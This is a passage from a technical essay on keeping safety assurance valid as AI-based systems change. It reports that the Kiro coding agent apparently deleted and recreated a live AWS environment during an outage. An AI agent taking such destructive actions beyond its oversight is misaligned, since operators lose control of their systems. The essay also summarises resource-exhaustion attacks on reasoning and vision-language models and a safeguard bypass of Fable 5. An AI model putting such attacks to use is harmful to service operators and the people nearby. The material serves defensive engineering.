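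The results vary widely with the model and the attack. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, the ReasoningBomb attack increased o1's reasoning by only 12%. *SMTrap* (2026) reports that the same attack kept Claude Opus 4.7 reasoning for 47 seconds on average and DeepSeek v4-pro for 1,876. Server speed explains part of this gap, because the times differ by a factor of 40 but the token counts by a factor of only 12. Under AutoDoS, an older attack, the times were 302 seconds for Claude and 901 for DeepSeek. A team that switches to another supplier's model may therefore become much more or much less exposed, and testing with only one attack could mislead it about which.

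### Defences against costly requests

Limiting the length of the output was not a practical defence on Li and colleagues' small server. A limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and a limit of 256 still left the service slow. A limit of 128 worked but was too short to be useful.

Detection is also difficult. Li and colleagues tried a detector that stops repetitive output, but the service still collapsed after a few dozen more hostile requests. The detector also slowed the service for everybody because it had to inspect every answer. Liu and colleagues' requests got past a combined check of inputs and outputs 98.4% of the time. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) made responses up to 31.5 times longer, and they report that their attack remained effective under several mitigations.

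Kumar and colleagues tested ways of cleaning up the fetched text, and each made the answers less accurate. Using a second model to remove irrelevant passages roughly halved accuracy in one version of the attack and reduced it to zero in another. Rewording the text worked better. It kept the amount of reasoning between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, though accuracy fell from 60% to 40% or 50%, depending on the version of the attack.

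Fairer scheduling was the most successful defence in these experiments. Li and colleagues' server worked on each request for a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, then returned it to the queue and moved on to the next, so no request could hold the hardware for long. This kept the service running against a single attacker, but it slowed legitimate requests that needed long answers, and several attackers at once could still clog the queue. The survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes resource limits as generally effective, but identifies limits that adapt the depth of reasoning to the request as a topic for further research.

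Shumailov and colleagues proposed that engineers plan for the worst case instead of the average and limit the resources one input may consume. Timing evidence in an assurance case would then have to cover the input that takes longest to process, out of all those anyone can send.

The warehouse vehicle's present image model does about the same amount of work on every picture, so ordinary timing runs may be enough. Variation in running time would matter if its makers switched to a vision-language model, which describes in text what the camera sees and can take longer over some scenes than others. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, slowed three such models by a factor of up to 6.96 by putting specially chosen text into road scenes. With text printed on real signs, the largest slowdown was a factor of 4.74.

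If the vehicle's half-second delay grew by a factor of 4.74, it would travel 4.7 metres before braking and need 6.7 metres in total to stop. It would hit a person 5 metres away, even on a dry floor. A controller that brakes whenever an answer is late would prevent this, but anyone with a sign that delays the answers could then hold up the vehicle for as long as the sign stayed in view.

### Agents that can change live systems

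AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, can interrupt a service while working on it. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported such a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's four unnamed sources described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 that involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had reportedly let it fix a problem without supervision. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's claim that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment.

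Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The interruption affected only one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. No customer asked about it. The company told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization before it acts unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

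The two accounts can be reconciled, because the deletion required both the permissions and Kiro's use of them. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or discuss what Kiro did. The company is right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake by hand, but it is unknown whether an engineer would have been as likely to make it. Amazon has not published its internal report.

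The lack of a second person's approval probably mattered more than the choice of tool. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reproduces Financial Times text citing employees who said the AI tools were given the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which was normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A safety case that relies on a second engineer's review has to cover changes by agents too.

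### Losing a model that someone else runs

Products can also lose access to a supplier's model. An outage may last minutes or hours. When a supplier retires a model, customers usually get notice, but they have to find a replacement and gather new evidence for it before the deadline. A supplier can also withdraw a model without warning.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic cut off every customer because the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

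Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cause was a way around the model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found and used to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argues that this revealed no special capability, because several weaker models could do the same. The company has an interest in that conclusion, although it says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

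The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension. McCann (2026) counts 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, and Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The suspension of Fable 5 also applied on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform, so buying the model through a second cloud provider would not have helped. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers who had already tested one of them as a substitute could switch to it. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and probably few products relied on it yet. A suspension a year after release could have done far more harm.

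When the service returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days therefore needed to repeat at least their coding tests.

### What a dependency costs in hours

A short calculation shows how much a dependency on a model can reduce availability. Suppose that a product's own software, its core, works 99.95% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the core is down for about 4.4 of them. The product also needs a supplier's model that works 99.5% of the time. If the core and the model fail independently, the share of the year in which both work is:

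0.9995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.9945

That leaves 48 hours of downtime a year, nearly all of it due to the model. Even a perfect core would only reduce the total to 44 hours.

Now suppose the makers add a fallback, a simpler or older function that takes over when the model fails, and it covers 95% of the model's downtime. Users then notice only 5% of the model's 0.5%, or 0.025%, and the result is:

0.9995 × 0.99975 ≈ 0.99925

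Downtime falls to about 6.6 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core alone | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |
| Core that needs the model | 99.45% | 48 hours |
| With a fallback for 95% of model downtime | 99.925% | 6.6 hours |
| With the same fallback, if a fifth of model downtime also disables it | 99.83% | 15 hours |

The 48-hour total depends little on the assumption that the core and the model fail independently. If they never failed at the same time, the total would still be about 48 hours, and if every core failure happened during a model failure, it would be 44.

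The fallback figure is much more sensitive. Suppose the 95% comes from drills in which engineers switch off only the model. In real use, a fifth of the model's downtime, or 8.8 hours, might have a cause that also stops the fallback. Users would notice all of those hours, plus 5% of the model's other 35 hours and the core's 4.4 hours. The total is about 15 hours, more than twice the estimate based on the drills.

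Such shared causes are common enough to plan for. The Financial Times text on the Kiro incident also mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that took down OpenAI's ChatGPT and other companies' services. A product that ran on AWS and used ChatGPT as its fallback could have lost both at once. ilert's *Postmortem Library* lists ChatGPT among the services that recent Cloudflare outages disrupted. During its November outage, Cloudflare switched two of its services to an older version of its proxy. This reduced the damage but didn't end it, because the older version was reading the same bad file.

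An annual average also doesn't show how long a single interruption can last. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 430 hours, as much downtime as a model that works 99.5% of the time would have in nearly ten years. Stored answers might cover a gap of an hour, but over 18 days many of them would go out of date. The calculation also counts the product as available whenever the fallback responds, even if its answers are worse.

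People improvise when they have no prepared fallback. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies about who approved their emergency routing changes, whether anyone set up new services or supplier accounts "just for now", and whether there is a plan to undo these workarounds. Each workaround also changes the system and may put existing evidence in doubt long after the outage ends.

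## Finding which evidence a change has invalidated

After a retraining, a change of chip or an emergency workaround, engineers have to work out which evidence still holds. A large system can have too much evidence to reread every week. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, where a single safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

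Change-impact analysis replaces the rereading with a lookup, in four steps:

1. For each piece of evidence, engineers record what it depends on, such as a model version, a set of test pictures or a computer.
2. When something changes, they search the records for everything that depends on it.
3. They mark each match as still valid, due for a rerun, or waiting for a person's decision.
4. They follow the links from the marked evidence up to the claims that rest on it. Those claims stay in doubt until someone has dealt with the evidence.

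The links in step 4 must be machine-readable. Many teams draw their assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a tree with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) goes further and gives every part of the case a formal meaning, so that software can work out the effect of a change. The same analysis is laborious and error-prone when the case is written in ordinary prose.

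### Retraining the camera model

The warehouse vehicle's main claim, that it stops before it reaches a person, comes down to one inequality:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) < detection distance

With the original figures, the comparison is 3 metres against 5. The braking trials supply the deceleration, the timing runs the delay, and the detection tests the distance.

Now the makers retrain the camera model on last month's pictures and leave the brakes alone.

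| Evidence or assumption | What it depends on | After the retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Braking trials | Brakes, load, floor | Keep |
| Battery charger tests | Charger, battery | Keep |
| Dry floor, working lights, clean lens | The warehouse | Keep |
| Detection tests | Weights, confidence threshold, test pictures | Rerun |
| Timing runs | Size of the model, serving code, computer | A person confirms that none of these changed |
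| The test pictures resemble the warehouse | Test pictures, the warehouse as it is now | A person decides |

The results of the timing runs are probably still valid, because a retrained model of the same size does the same number of calculations. But if the runs take ten minutes, repeating them is easier than arguing that the old results still apply.

The last row needs more thought. The makers may have retrained the model because the warehouse had started a night shift, in which case the old test pictures no longer represent the warehouse. Or, if last month's training pictures included some of the test pictures, the new model would score well on those simply because it was trained on them.

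The main claim is in doubt until the detection tests are complete, even though most of the evidence supporting it is sound. If the new model detects people at 4.5 metres, the inequality still holds, but the margin shrinks from 2 metres to 1.5. If it detects them only at 2.8 metres, the claim is false, and the makers have to slow the vehicle down or keep the old model.

Change-impact analysis saves much more work on the parts around a learned component than on the component itself. Suppose a full assessment takes 90 days: 60 for the brakes, electrics and battery, and 30 for the camera model. The analysis spares the makers the 60 days. The other 30 are still more than four times the week between releases, and that work is hard to divide further because retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input.

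### Looking up the affected evidence

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) presents a lookup of this kind for a very similar machine, a factory vehicle with a camera model for emergency braking. A safety argument that holds on one factory floor may fail on another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles, and the lookup is meant to find the broken parts without re-examining the whole argument.

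Each piece of evidence has semantic tags, which are keywords such as "detection" or "braking distance". A database holds the evidence and its tags. When something changes, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the tool highlights the matching evidence in the tree.

Cheng and colleagues also turn each piece of evidence or assumption into a measurement or a logical formula, so that a computer can check whether it is still true. In one of their examples, a false alarm that makes a vehicle brake is only a nuisance as long as nothing hits the vehicle from behind. The formula therefore assumes that any following vehicle stays at least its own maximum braking distance away. If a factory brings in heavier trucks that need 4 metres to stop but follow at 3, the assumption is false. A tool that stores both distances can detect this without anyone rereading the argument.

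The next step depends on what the change has invalidated. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers update the stored figures and close the task. If some of it has failed, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument itself no longer fits, they have to rewrite it. Replacing a model that detects whole objects with one that labels every pixel would require such a rewrite, because the two make different kinds of mistakes.

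Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that displays the tree and turns invalid evidence red. They did not measure how much time it saves or how often a search misses something. One of their examples also shows how a correct formula can mislead. They derive that processing more camera frames per second doesn't reduce safety, because it only shortens the distance the vehicle travels before it reacts. But the formula has no term for computing load, and more frames also give the computer more work, which could delay every answer.

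A tag either matches or it doesn't. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a finer scale, in which each record states how strongly the evidence depends on a component. The effect of a change then depends on its size as well:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

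"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until the test has run again, although it can support an existing authorization until a set deadline. This would let a team that releases weekly keep running a system it has already approved while it reruns the tests.

Someone still has to decide whether a retraining is a minor or major change. The vehicle's detection tests depend critically on the model, so a minor change would require a retest and a major one would invalidate the tests. Since nobody can tell which it is by inspecting the weights, the cautious choice is to treat every retraining as major.

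The scale can also be too strict. In Srivastava's worked example, an invented customer-service agent issues refunds, and a server rejects any above a limit "regardless of model content". A major update to the model still invalidates the evidence for this check, because the record lists the model as a critical dependency. If the server does ignore the model, that evidence should have remained valid. Srivastava states that the scheme has no empirical validation.

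### Rerunning the tools

Once a tool has marked the evidence that a change has invalidated, someone has to replace it. The Evidential Tool Bus is a framework that runs testing and verification tools, stores their output and links it to claims. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) tries the framework on an automated valet parking system, which parks a car after the driver has got out. The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving.

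The assurance case is written as a program in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule derives a claim from smaller claims. Every rule lists its inputs and outputs. For example, the requirements are the input to a step that turns them into formal specifications, and those specifications are an input to the steps that check the object detector, the path planner and the controller.

When the requirements change, the framework finds four claims that depend on them directly and always re-establishes those. Five more depend on them indirectly, and the framework re-establishes these only if the earlier steps produce a different result. For example, if an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a requirement and the formal specification stays the same, the planner and the controller need no new tests.

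In the warehouse, the retrained model would be an input to the detection tests, so the framework would rerun them. If the detection distance were still 5 metres, the stopping calculation would have the same inputs as before and would not need to be redone. But if the tests output only that distance, an unchanged result would not trigger any later steps, even if the new model had started to miss crouching workers.

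In a small trial, Sorokin and colleagues connected one testing tool, OpenSBT, which searches simulated drives for failures. They call their experience preliminary and give no figures for the work saved. They had to write and validate the Datalog rules by hand. They found this manageable for a simple case but expect it to be harder for a complete one. They did not try to establish how certain it is that OpenSBT has found all the failures.

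A short adapter program in their paper should give OpenSBT the specifications from its second input and the car's operating conditions from its third, but it reads both from the second. This is probably a mistake in the printed listing. If an adapter did run that way, the framework would rerun the tests whenever the operating conditions changed, but the tests would not use the new conditions.

Formal verification suits this kind of automation because a computer can repeat the whole analysis. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a model of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The analysis uses PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events such as the robot finishing its route or entering a forbidden zone. The paper's plugin reruns PRISM and regenerates the GSN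 argument whenever someone saves the file that lists the properties to check.

The plugin works and is free to download, but as Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, it runs only when the list of properties changes. A separate file describes the robot. In that file, each move on patrol uses 20% of the battery, so the four moves of the route leave 20%. If the robot got heavier and each move used 30%, it would have 10% left after three moves, below the 30% at which it abandons the mission. If an engineer entered the new figure in the robot's file, the old probability of success would stay in the assurance case until somebody next saved the list of properties.

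### Assurance cases that keep changing

A dynamic assurance case takes in new evidence while the system is running. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues presented an early version in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017). They wrote part of the case before deployment and left software to complete the rest whenever the system reconfigured itself.

One of Calinescu and colleagues' two proof-of-concept systems is an underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres. If a sensor slows down, the controller looks for a new combination of speed and sensors, verifies that it meets the requirements, and adds the result to the assurance case. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle stops. The researchers assume that the underlying system and its requirements are correct, so their method covers configuration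 changes that the designers allowed for, but not design mistakes.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose continuous assurance, which would connect such a case to the whole life of a system. Monitors would check the design's assumptions during operation and reopen a claim when an assumption fails or confidence falls below a threshold. After an update, an impact analysis would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then restore the affected claims in an order based on safety and the estimated cost of new evidence. So far, the researchers have built only the design stage. The monitors, the automated impact analysis and any support for learned components are future work.

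*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a reusable safety case outline, called the continuous-evolution pattern, for AI systems that change often. The main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The supporting arguments are that the update followed a verified change procedure, that the new version does not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that safety indicators from the running system stay within limits set in advance. The case also includes records of who approved the update.

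Lee and colleagues only outline this pattern. Their case study tests a different pattern by comparing how consistently pairs of reviewers scored 200 invented tenders with and without an AI system in the pair.

The word "significantly" is a weak point in the continuous-evolution pattern. If the old camera model misses 2 people in 200 pictures and the new one misses 4, the miss rate has doubled, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant. Comparing each version only with the previous one also lets small losses accumulate. If every weekly release shortened the detection distance by 10 centimetres, each might pass, but after 20 weeks the distance would be down to 3 metres, with no margin left. The inequality would reveal this drift because it compares the detection distance with a fixed physical requirement. Srivastava acknowledges the same gap in R-BED and advises organisations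 to limit cumulative change.

Research in this field often lacks realistic trials. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and record-keeping for machine learning in production. Many proposed an architecture or a prototype, but fewer evaluated it in realistic production settings.

### Writing down why a claim might fail

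An assurance case collects reasons to believe a claim, and a defeater is a recorded reason why the claim might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions". The defeater is that the drone might meet unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that the warehouse vehicle failed to brake for a visitor. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim. For example, the test pictures may include so few crouching workers that a good score proves little about them.

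Recording defeaters helps with change because answering one often creates a new dependency. Suppose the makers deal with the crouching workers by adding 400 pictures of them to the training data. If someone later deletes near-duplicates, including most of the 400, a file list shows only that the dataset got smaller. With a record of the defeater, people can also see that those pictures were added to deal with crouching workers.

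Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for such records. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria, which cover details such as who raised the defeater, what prompted it, which version of the system it concerned, how the team responded and what risk remains. A card should also state what would make the team reconsider the defeater. In the example of the crouching workers, that could be any removal of training pictures or any retraining.

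Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies of their own but have not yet run user studies. Cards also take time to write, and a team could easily produce hundreds that nobody reads.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Much of this work is writing and cross-checking, which language models do quickly. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies AI agents to drafting assurance cases for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about grading the defeaters that language models write.

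Accuracy is hard to measure because real assurance cases seldom have an agreed list of faults. Yu and colleagues had no such list when they tested four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) as reviewers. Each model reviewed four cases using three styles of prompt and four review criteria, with five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. The team could not calculate how many real faults the models had found or how many of the reported faults were real, so one member rated the reviews on scales from 1 (best) to 5.

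With detailed step-by-step prompts, average ratings for informativeness, which covers how well a review explains itself, ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 (lower is better). Ratings for coherence, which covers how often and how badly a review invents things, were worse, ranging from 1.5 to 2.95.

In a safety case for an infusion pump, two different claims were both labelled G3. The first, that the makers had dealt with the risk of giving too much of a drug, had no support, while the second, about giving too little, had plenty. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the first as unsupported, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both. All four models sometimes missed claims explicitly marked "undeveloped".

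The models also disagreed with one another. Their average scores for the cases were similar, but a standard measure of agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, fell between −0.16 and 0.15. A second model's approval therefore does little to confirm the first's. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but even a newer model can't check evidence it doesn't have. In this study, models criticised references to outside documents because they hadn't been given the documents.

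A language model that drafts a case can do more harm than one that reviews it. Asked to update the vehicle's case after the retraining, it might write that the camera detects people at 5 metres, "as the detection tests confirm", and cite the tests of the old version. The sentence would be grammatical, plausible and in the right place, but false if the new detection model needs people to be within 2.8 metres. When people write badly, their wording often exposes a weak argument, and a language model's fluent text lacks that warning.

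It is safer to let the testing tools fill in the results and to have software reject any result whose model hash doesn't match the model in service. A language model can then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in the safety argument. This is less risky than having it write the argument, because an engineer can dismiss a bad defeater in a few minutes, while a convincing argument for a false claim may lead to the vehicle hitting somebody.

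### Dependencies that nobody recorded

None of these methods can find a dependency that nobody has recorded, so they won't flag the affected evidence. For example, Cloudflare's database query relied on getting back only one set of columns, and a change to permissions broke that assumption.

In the earlier example, a new camera driver delivers darker images, but the record for the detection tests lists only the weights, the threshold and the test pictures. A search for the tag "camera driver" therefore finds nothing, and the Evidential Tool Bus wouldn't rerun the tests, because the driver isn't one of their declared inputs. Srivastava's rule that any change larger than a patch triggers a retest applies only to records that list no dependencies, and this one lists three. Srivastava reasonably calls undeclared dependencies a defect of the record, but that doesn't help find them.

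The monitors that Abeywickrama and colleagues plan could detect the darker images, but only if someone had recorded an assumption about brightness. Gohar and colleagues make the same criticism of continuous assurance in general, because people must specify its triggers in advance. Defeaters are slightly more likely to help here, because an engineer who asks what could make the detection tests misleading may well think of the lighting without having heard of the driver.

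Lee and colleagues point out that a model's supplier may update it without notice, leaving the product's makers with no known change to check against their records. Subsystem teams can help by recording what they assume about one another's parts.

A team can find some hidden dependencies by logging every file and service that a test actually uses. It can find others by rerunning some of the evidence that the analysis has cleared. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating part of the testing because the argument may have gaps. If the team reran a random tenth of the cleared evidence every week, each item would have about a 75% chance of being rerun within 13 weeks (1 − 0.9¹³).

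Even that would miss the darker images. The detection tests use stored pictures from before the new driver, so the model would still pass. To catch the problem, the makers would have to take new pictures through the new driver or notice that the vehicle had begun to report fewer people.

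## Combining the assurance of many subsystems

Unrecorded dependencies are especially hard to find between parts that different teams built and tested. In 2020 an Airbus A330, flight CI202, lost three flight computers one after another while landing in Taipei. The Software Engineering Institute has since modelled the failure with a working group that includes the US aviation regulator, NASA, Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

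The plane had three copies of a self-checking pair, which is two functions that different teams write and that run on separate processors to calculate the same value. If their values differ by more than a set amount, the system treats this as an error and switches to the next copy. The functions calculate rudder commands in the air and wheel commands on the ground. The plane bounced as it touched down, which left one function in air mode while the other was in ground mode. Their values disagreed, so the system rejected the first pair, and then the second and third for the same reason.

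On this account, every function worked correctly for the mode it was in. The comparison assumed that both functions read their sensors at the same moment, which the bounce made untrue. Having three copies did not help, because the same bad landing disabled them all.

### What each part assumes about the others

Engineers can write such assumptions down as contracts. A component's contract lists what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold.

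Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) includes a toy example with two components, A and B, that each accept only inputs below 20. A guarantees an output of less than twice its input, and B guarantees an output of less than its input plus 15. If A feeds B and the system's input stays below 10, A's output stays below 20, which B can accept, and B's output stays below 35.

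Suppose the team that owns A improves it, and A's output can now reach three times its input. A meets its new specification and B hasn't changed, but B may now receive inputs close to 30, so its guarantee no longer applies. Rerunning B's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because they all use inputs below 20.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) points out that a component's environment includes all the other components as well as the outside world. In principle, then, a change anywhere can undermine the evidence for any component. Contracts, which state what each component guarantees to the others, make this manageable. If a new version of component A still meets its old guarantee, the owners of component B have nothing to re-check. A's specialists still have to supply the argument and evidence that A meets its guarantee.

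The idea is old, but few engineers use it. Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Creating Better System Models*, blame a lack of commercial tools, poor integration with engineers' existing modelling software, and results that are hard to interpret. Some of these researchers work for MathWorks, which sells modelling software, but model checker users will recognise the complaint about hard-to-interpret results.

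### Contracts for analyses

A single function such as emergency braking needs several kinds of analysis. De Niz, in *Scalable Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separates three: whether the software calculates the right action (say, full braking), whether it does so at the right time (within 100 ms), and whether the action has the right physical effect. Different specialists answer these questions with different mathematics, and each assumes the others' work is correct. For example, a control engineer may assume that every command arrives on time without knowing what else runs on the same processor.

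The Software Engineering Institute's Large Scale Assurance project tries to make these assumptions explicit with analysis contracts. An analysis contract records what an analysis assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. The institute's July 2023 briefing to the US Army gives one for latency, the time from a sensor reading to the resulting action:

| Part of the contract | Contents |
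|---|---|
| Input | The maximum latency for each path through the system |
| Assumptions | Every task runs at fixed intervals and meets its deadline, along with conditions on the deadlines and on how tasks pass data |
| Analysis | Calculate the response time of each path |
| Guarantee | No response time exceeds its maximum |

Engineers can deal with an assumption in three ways. If the design model already contains the relevant figure, the tool compares the two. If the assumption needs its own analysis, a second contract can guarantee it. For example, a scheduling contract can guarantee that every task meets its deadline, given further assumptions about priorities and periods. If nobody can check the assumption yet, the tool records it as a proof obligation. Engineers can't check that tasks run at fixed intervals, for instance, until the code is written.

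Linking contracts like this produces a tree with a claim about the whole system at the top. Z3, a constraint solver, then checks whether the guarantees of some analyses satisfy the assumptions of others. Because a constraint solver searches for values that meet a list of logical conditions, it can also fill in missing values. If engineers know only that a task will use 40% of a processor, Z3 might provisionally assign it 4 ms of work every 10 ms, and someone has to confirm those values later.

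Ordinary programs do the specialists' calculations because they are much faster than Z3, which uses their results as correct without repeating the work. If the latency program has a bug, the argument built on it will look complete but be wrong. The researchers want to connect the contracts to machine-checked proofs of the underlying timing theory, which would remove some of that risk.

They also plan to organise each subsystem's existing results into an assurance architecture, and to combine these architectures whenever the system gains a new capability. This requires detecting and removing inconsistencies between the architectures. The briefing's examples show the solver doing both, but they all start from a tidy design model rather than from the old test reports that most large systems have.

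### A more accurate model and a late controller

Suppose a later version of the warehouse vehicle runs two tasks on one processor. The vision task runs the image model every 10 ms. The control task adjusts the motor and brakes every 15 ms and needs 4.5 ms of processor time. Each task must finish before its next run is due. The vision task has priority because its period is shorter, so it interrupts the control task whenever a new image arrives. The periods come from the institute's briefing, and the running times are invented.

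The control task waits longest when both tasks become due at the same moment. With the old image model, vision runs for 4 ms and control for the next 4.5, so control finishes at 8.5 ms. The new model is more accurate but takes 6 ms:

1. From 0 to 6 ms, the vision task processes the first image.
2. From 6 to 10 ms, the control task does 4 ms of its work.
3. From 10 to 16 ms, the vision task interrupts it to process the second image.
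4. From 16 to 16.5 ms, the control task does its last half millisecond, 1.5 ms after its deadline.

The general formula for the control task's worst response time R is:

R = 4.5 + (number of images that arrive before R) × vision time

R appears on both sides of the equation, so engineers start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing. With one image, R is 10.5 ms. By then a second image has arrived, so R becomes 16.5 ms. The third image isn't due until 20 ms, so R stays at 16.5 ms.

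When the model takes 2 ms longer, the controller finishes 8 ms later. Most of that delay appears as soon as the vision time passes 5.5 ms. At 5.5 ms, control finishes at 10 ms, just as the next image arrives. At 5.6 ms, control has to wait for the whole second image and finishes at 15.7 ms, which is already too late.

The usual checks would probably miss this. The detection test results improve, and the vision team's timing runs pass because 6 ms fits within the task's 10 ms period. The processor is busy only 90% of the time (60% for vision and 30% for control), which looks like spare capacity. A contract that limited the vision task to 5.5 ms would reveal the problem before anyone installed the model. *Pacti* (2023) is a tool for deriving such limits. Given the contracts of the existing parts and a requirement for the whole, it can calculate the contract that a missing part would have to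 meet.

In the briefing's version of the example, the scheduling analysis assumes that the longer period is a whole multiple of the shorter. Since 15 isn't a multiple of 10, the solver reports a broken assumption and suggests a control period of 20 ms. The control task would still take up to 16.5 ms to finish, but that would fit within the new period.

The tool can also suggest another analysis that doesn't need the periods to be multiples. This would have been the better answer with the old model, because the 15 ms design was sound and only the choice of analysis was wrong. It doesn't help with the new model. A classic scheduling theorem guarantees that two tasks meet their deadlines, whatever their periods, if they use no more than about 83% of the processor. These tasks use 90%, and the exact calculation shows that the deadline is missed.

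### Checking the repair

Running the control task every 20 ms instead of every 15 ms fixes the timing but can make the control unstable. Suppose the task corrects the vehicle's speed and holds each correction until it next runs. Over 15 ms, the correction changes the speed by 1.8 times the error. A vehicle that is 10 mm/s too fast will next be 8 mm/s too slow, then 6.4 mm/s too fast, and the error dies away. Over 20 ms, the same correction changes the speed by 2.4 times the error. The vehicle will next be 14 mm/s too slow, then 19.6 mm/s too fast, and the swings keep growing until the motor or brakes reach their limits.

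After the switch to a more accurate camera model, engineers could restore the factor of 1.8 by making each correction a quarter weaker. But the vehicle would then respond differently to the same error, so someone would have to decide whether the old braking trials still apply.

The solver can only enforce the constraints in its plan. In its briefing, the institute lists control stability among the analyses it wants to combine, but if nobody adds a stability contract for this vehicle, Z3 will accept the 20 ms period without reporting a problem.

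It is sometimes better to remove the dependency. *Property Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (2024) gives partitioned operating systems as an example of a design that makes assurance arguments easier to check. Such a system gives each task its own fixed slots of processor time. A slow image model would still deliver its own answers late, which matters, but it couldn't delay the controller. However, one task can't use another's idle slots, so the vehicle may need a faster processor.

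### What the institute has shown so far

By the 2023 briefing, the working group had modelled flight CI202 and was still building an argument that would have exposed the flaw. The Software Engineering Institute's page on its tool presents that argument as complete. The argument combines a timing analysis, a calculation of availability, and a contract requiring both functions in a pair to read their sensors at exactly the same time. The design failed the tool's check because it couldn't guarantee this when each function had its own sensor and its own thread to read it. The group changed the model so that each pair shares one sensor and one thread, and the model then passed.

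This improves on a diagram of the argument because the tool evaluates the model and identifies the part that fails. The work shows that a contract can express the missing assumption, but the group already knew what had gone wrong. A team without that knowledge might not have thought to write the assumption down before the flight. The repair also has a drawback, because if a shared sensor is wrong, both functions will agree on the wrong mode and comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

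It is still unknown whether any of this speeds up re-assurance. The tool's page gives no figure for time saved, and the Software Engineering Institute's notice for a November 2024 talk on Large Scale Assurance describes the problem but gives no results. The flight example also doesn't contain a learned component.

### DARPA's certification programme

DARPA (2019) launched a larger effort, Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), partly because the US military has to re-evaluate a certified subsystem before using it in another system. DARPA's programme page, *ARCOS*, attributes slow certification to human evaluators, who face more evidence than they can absorb, and to the lack of a sound way to divide an evaluation into parts and recombine the results.

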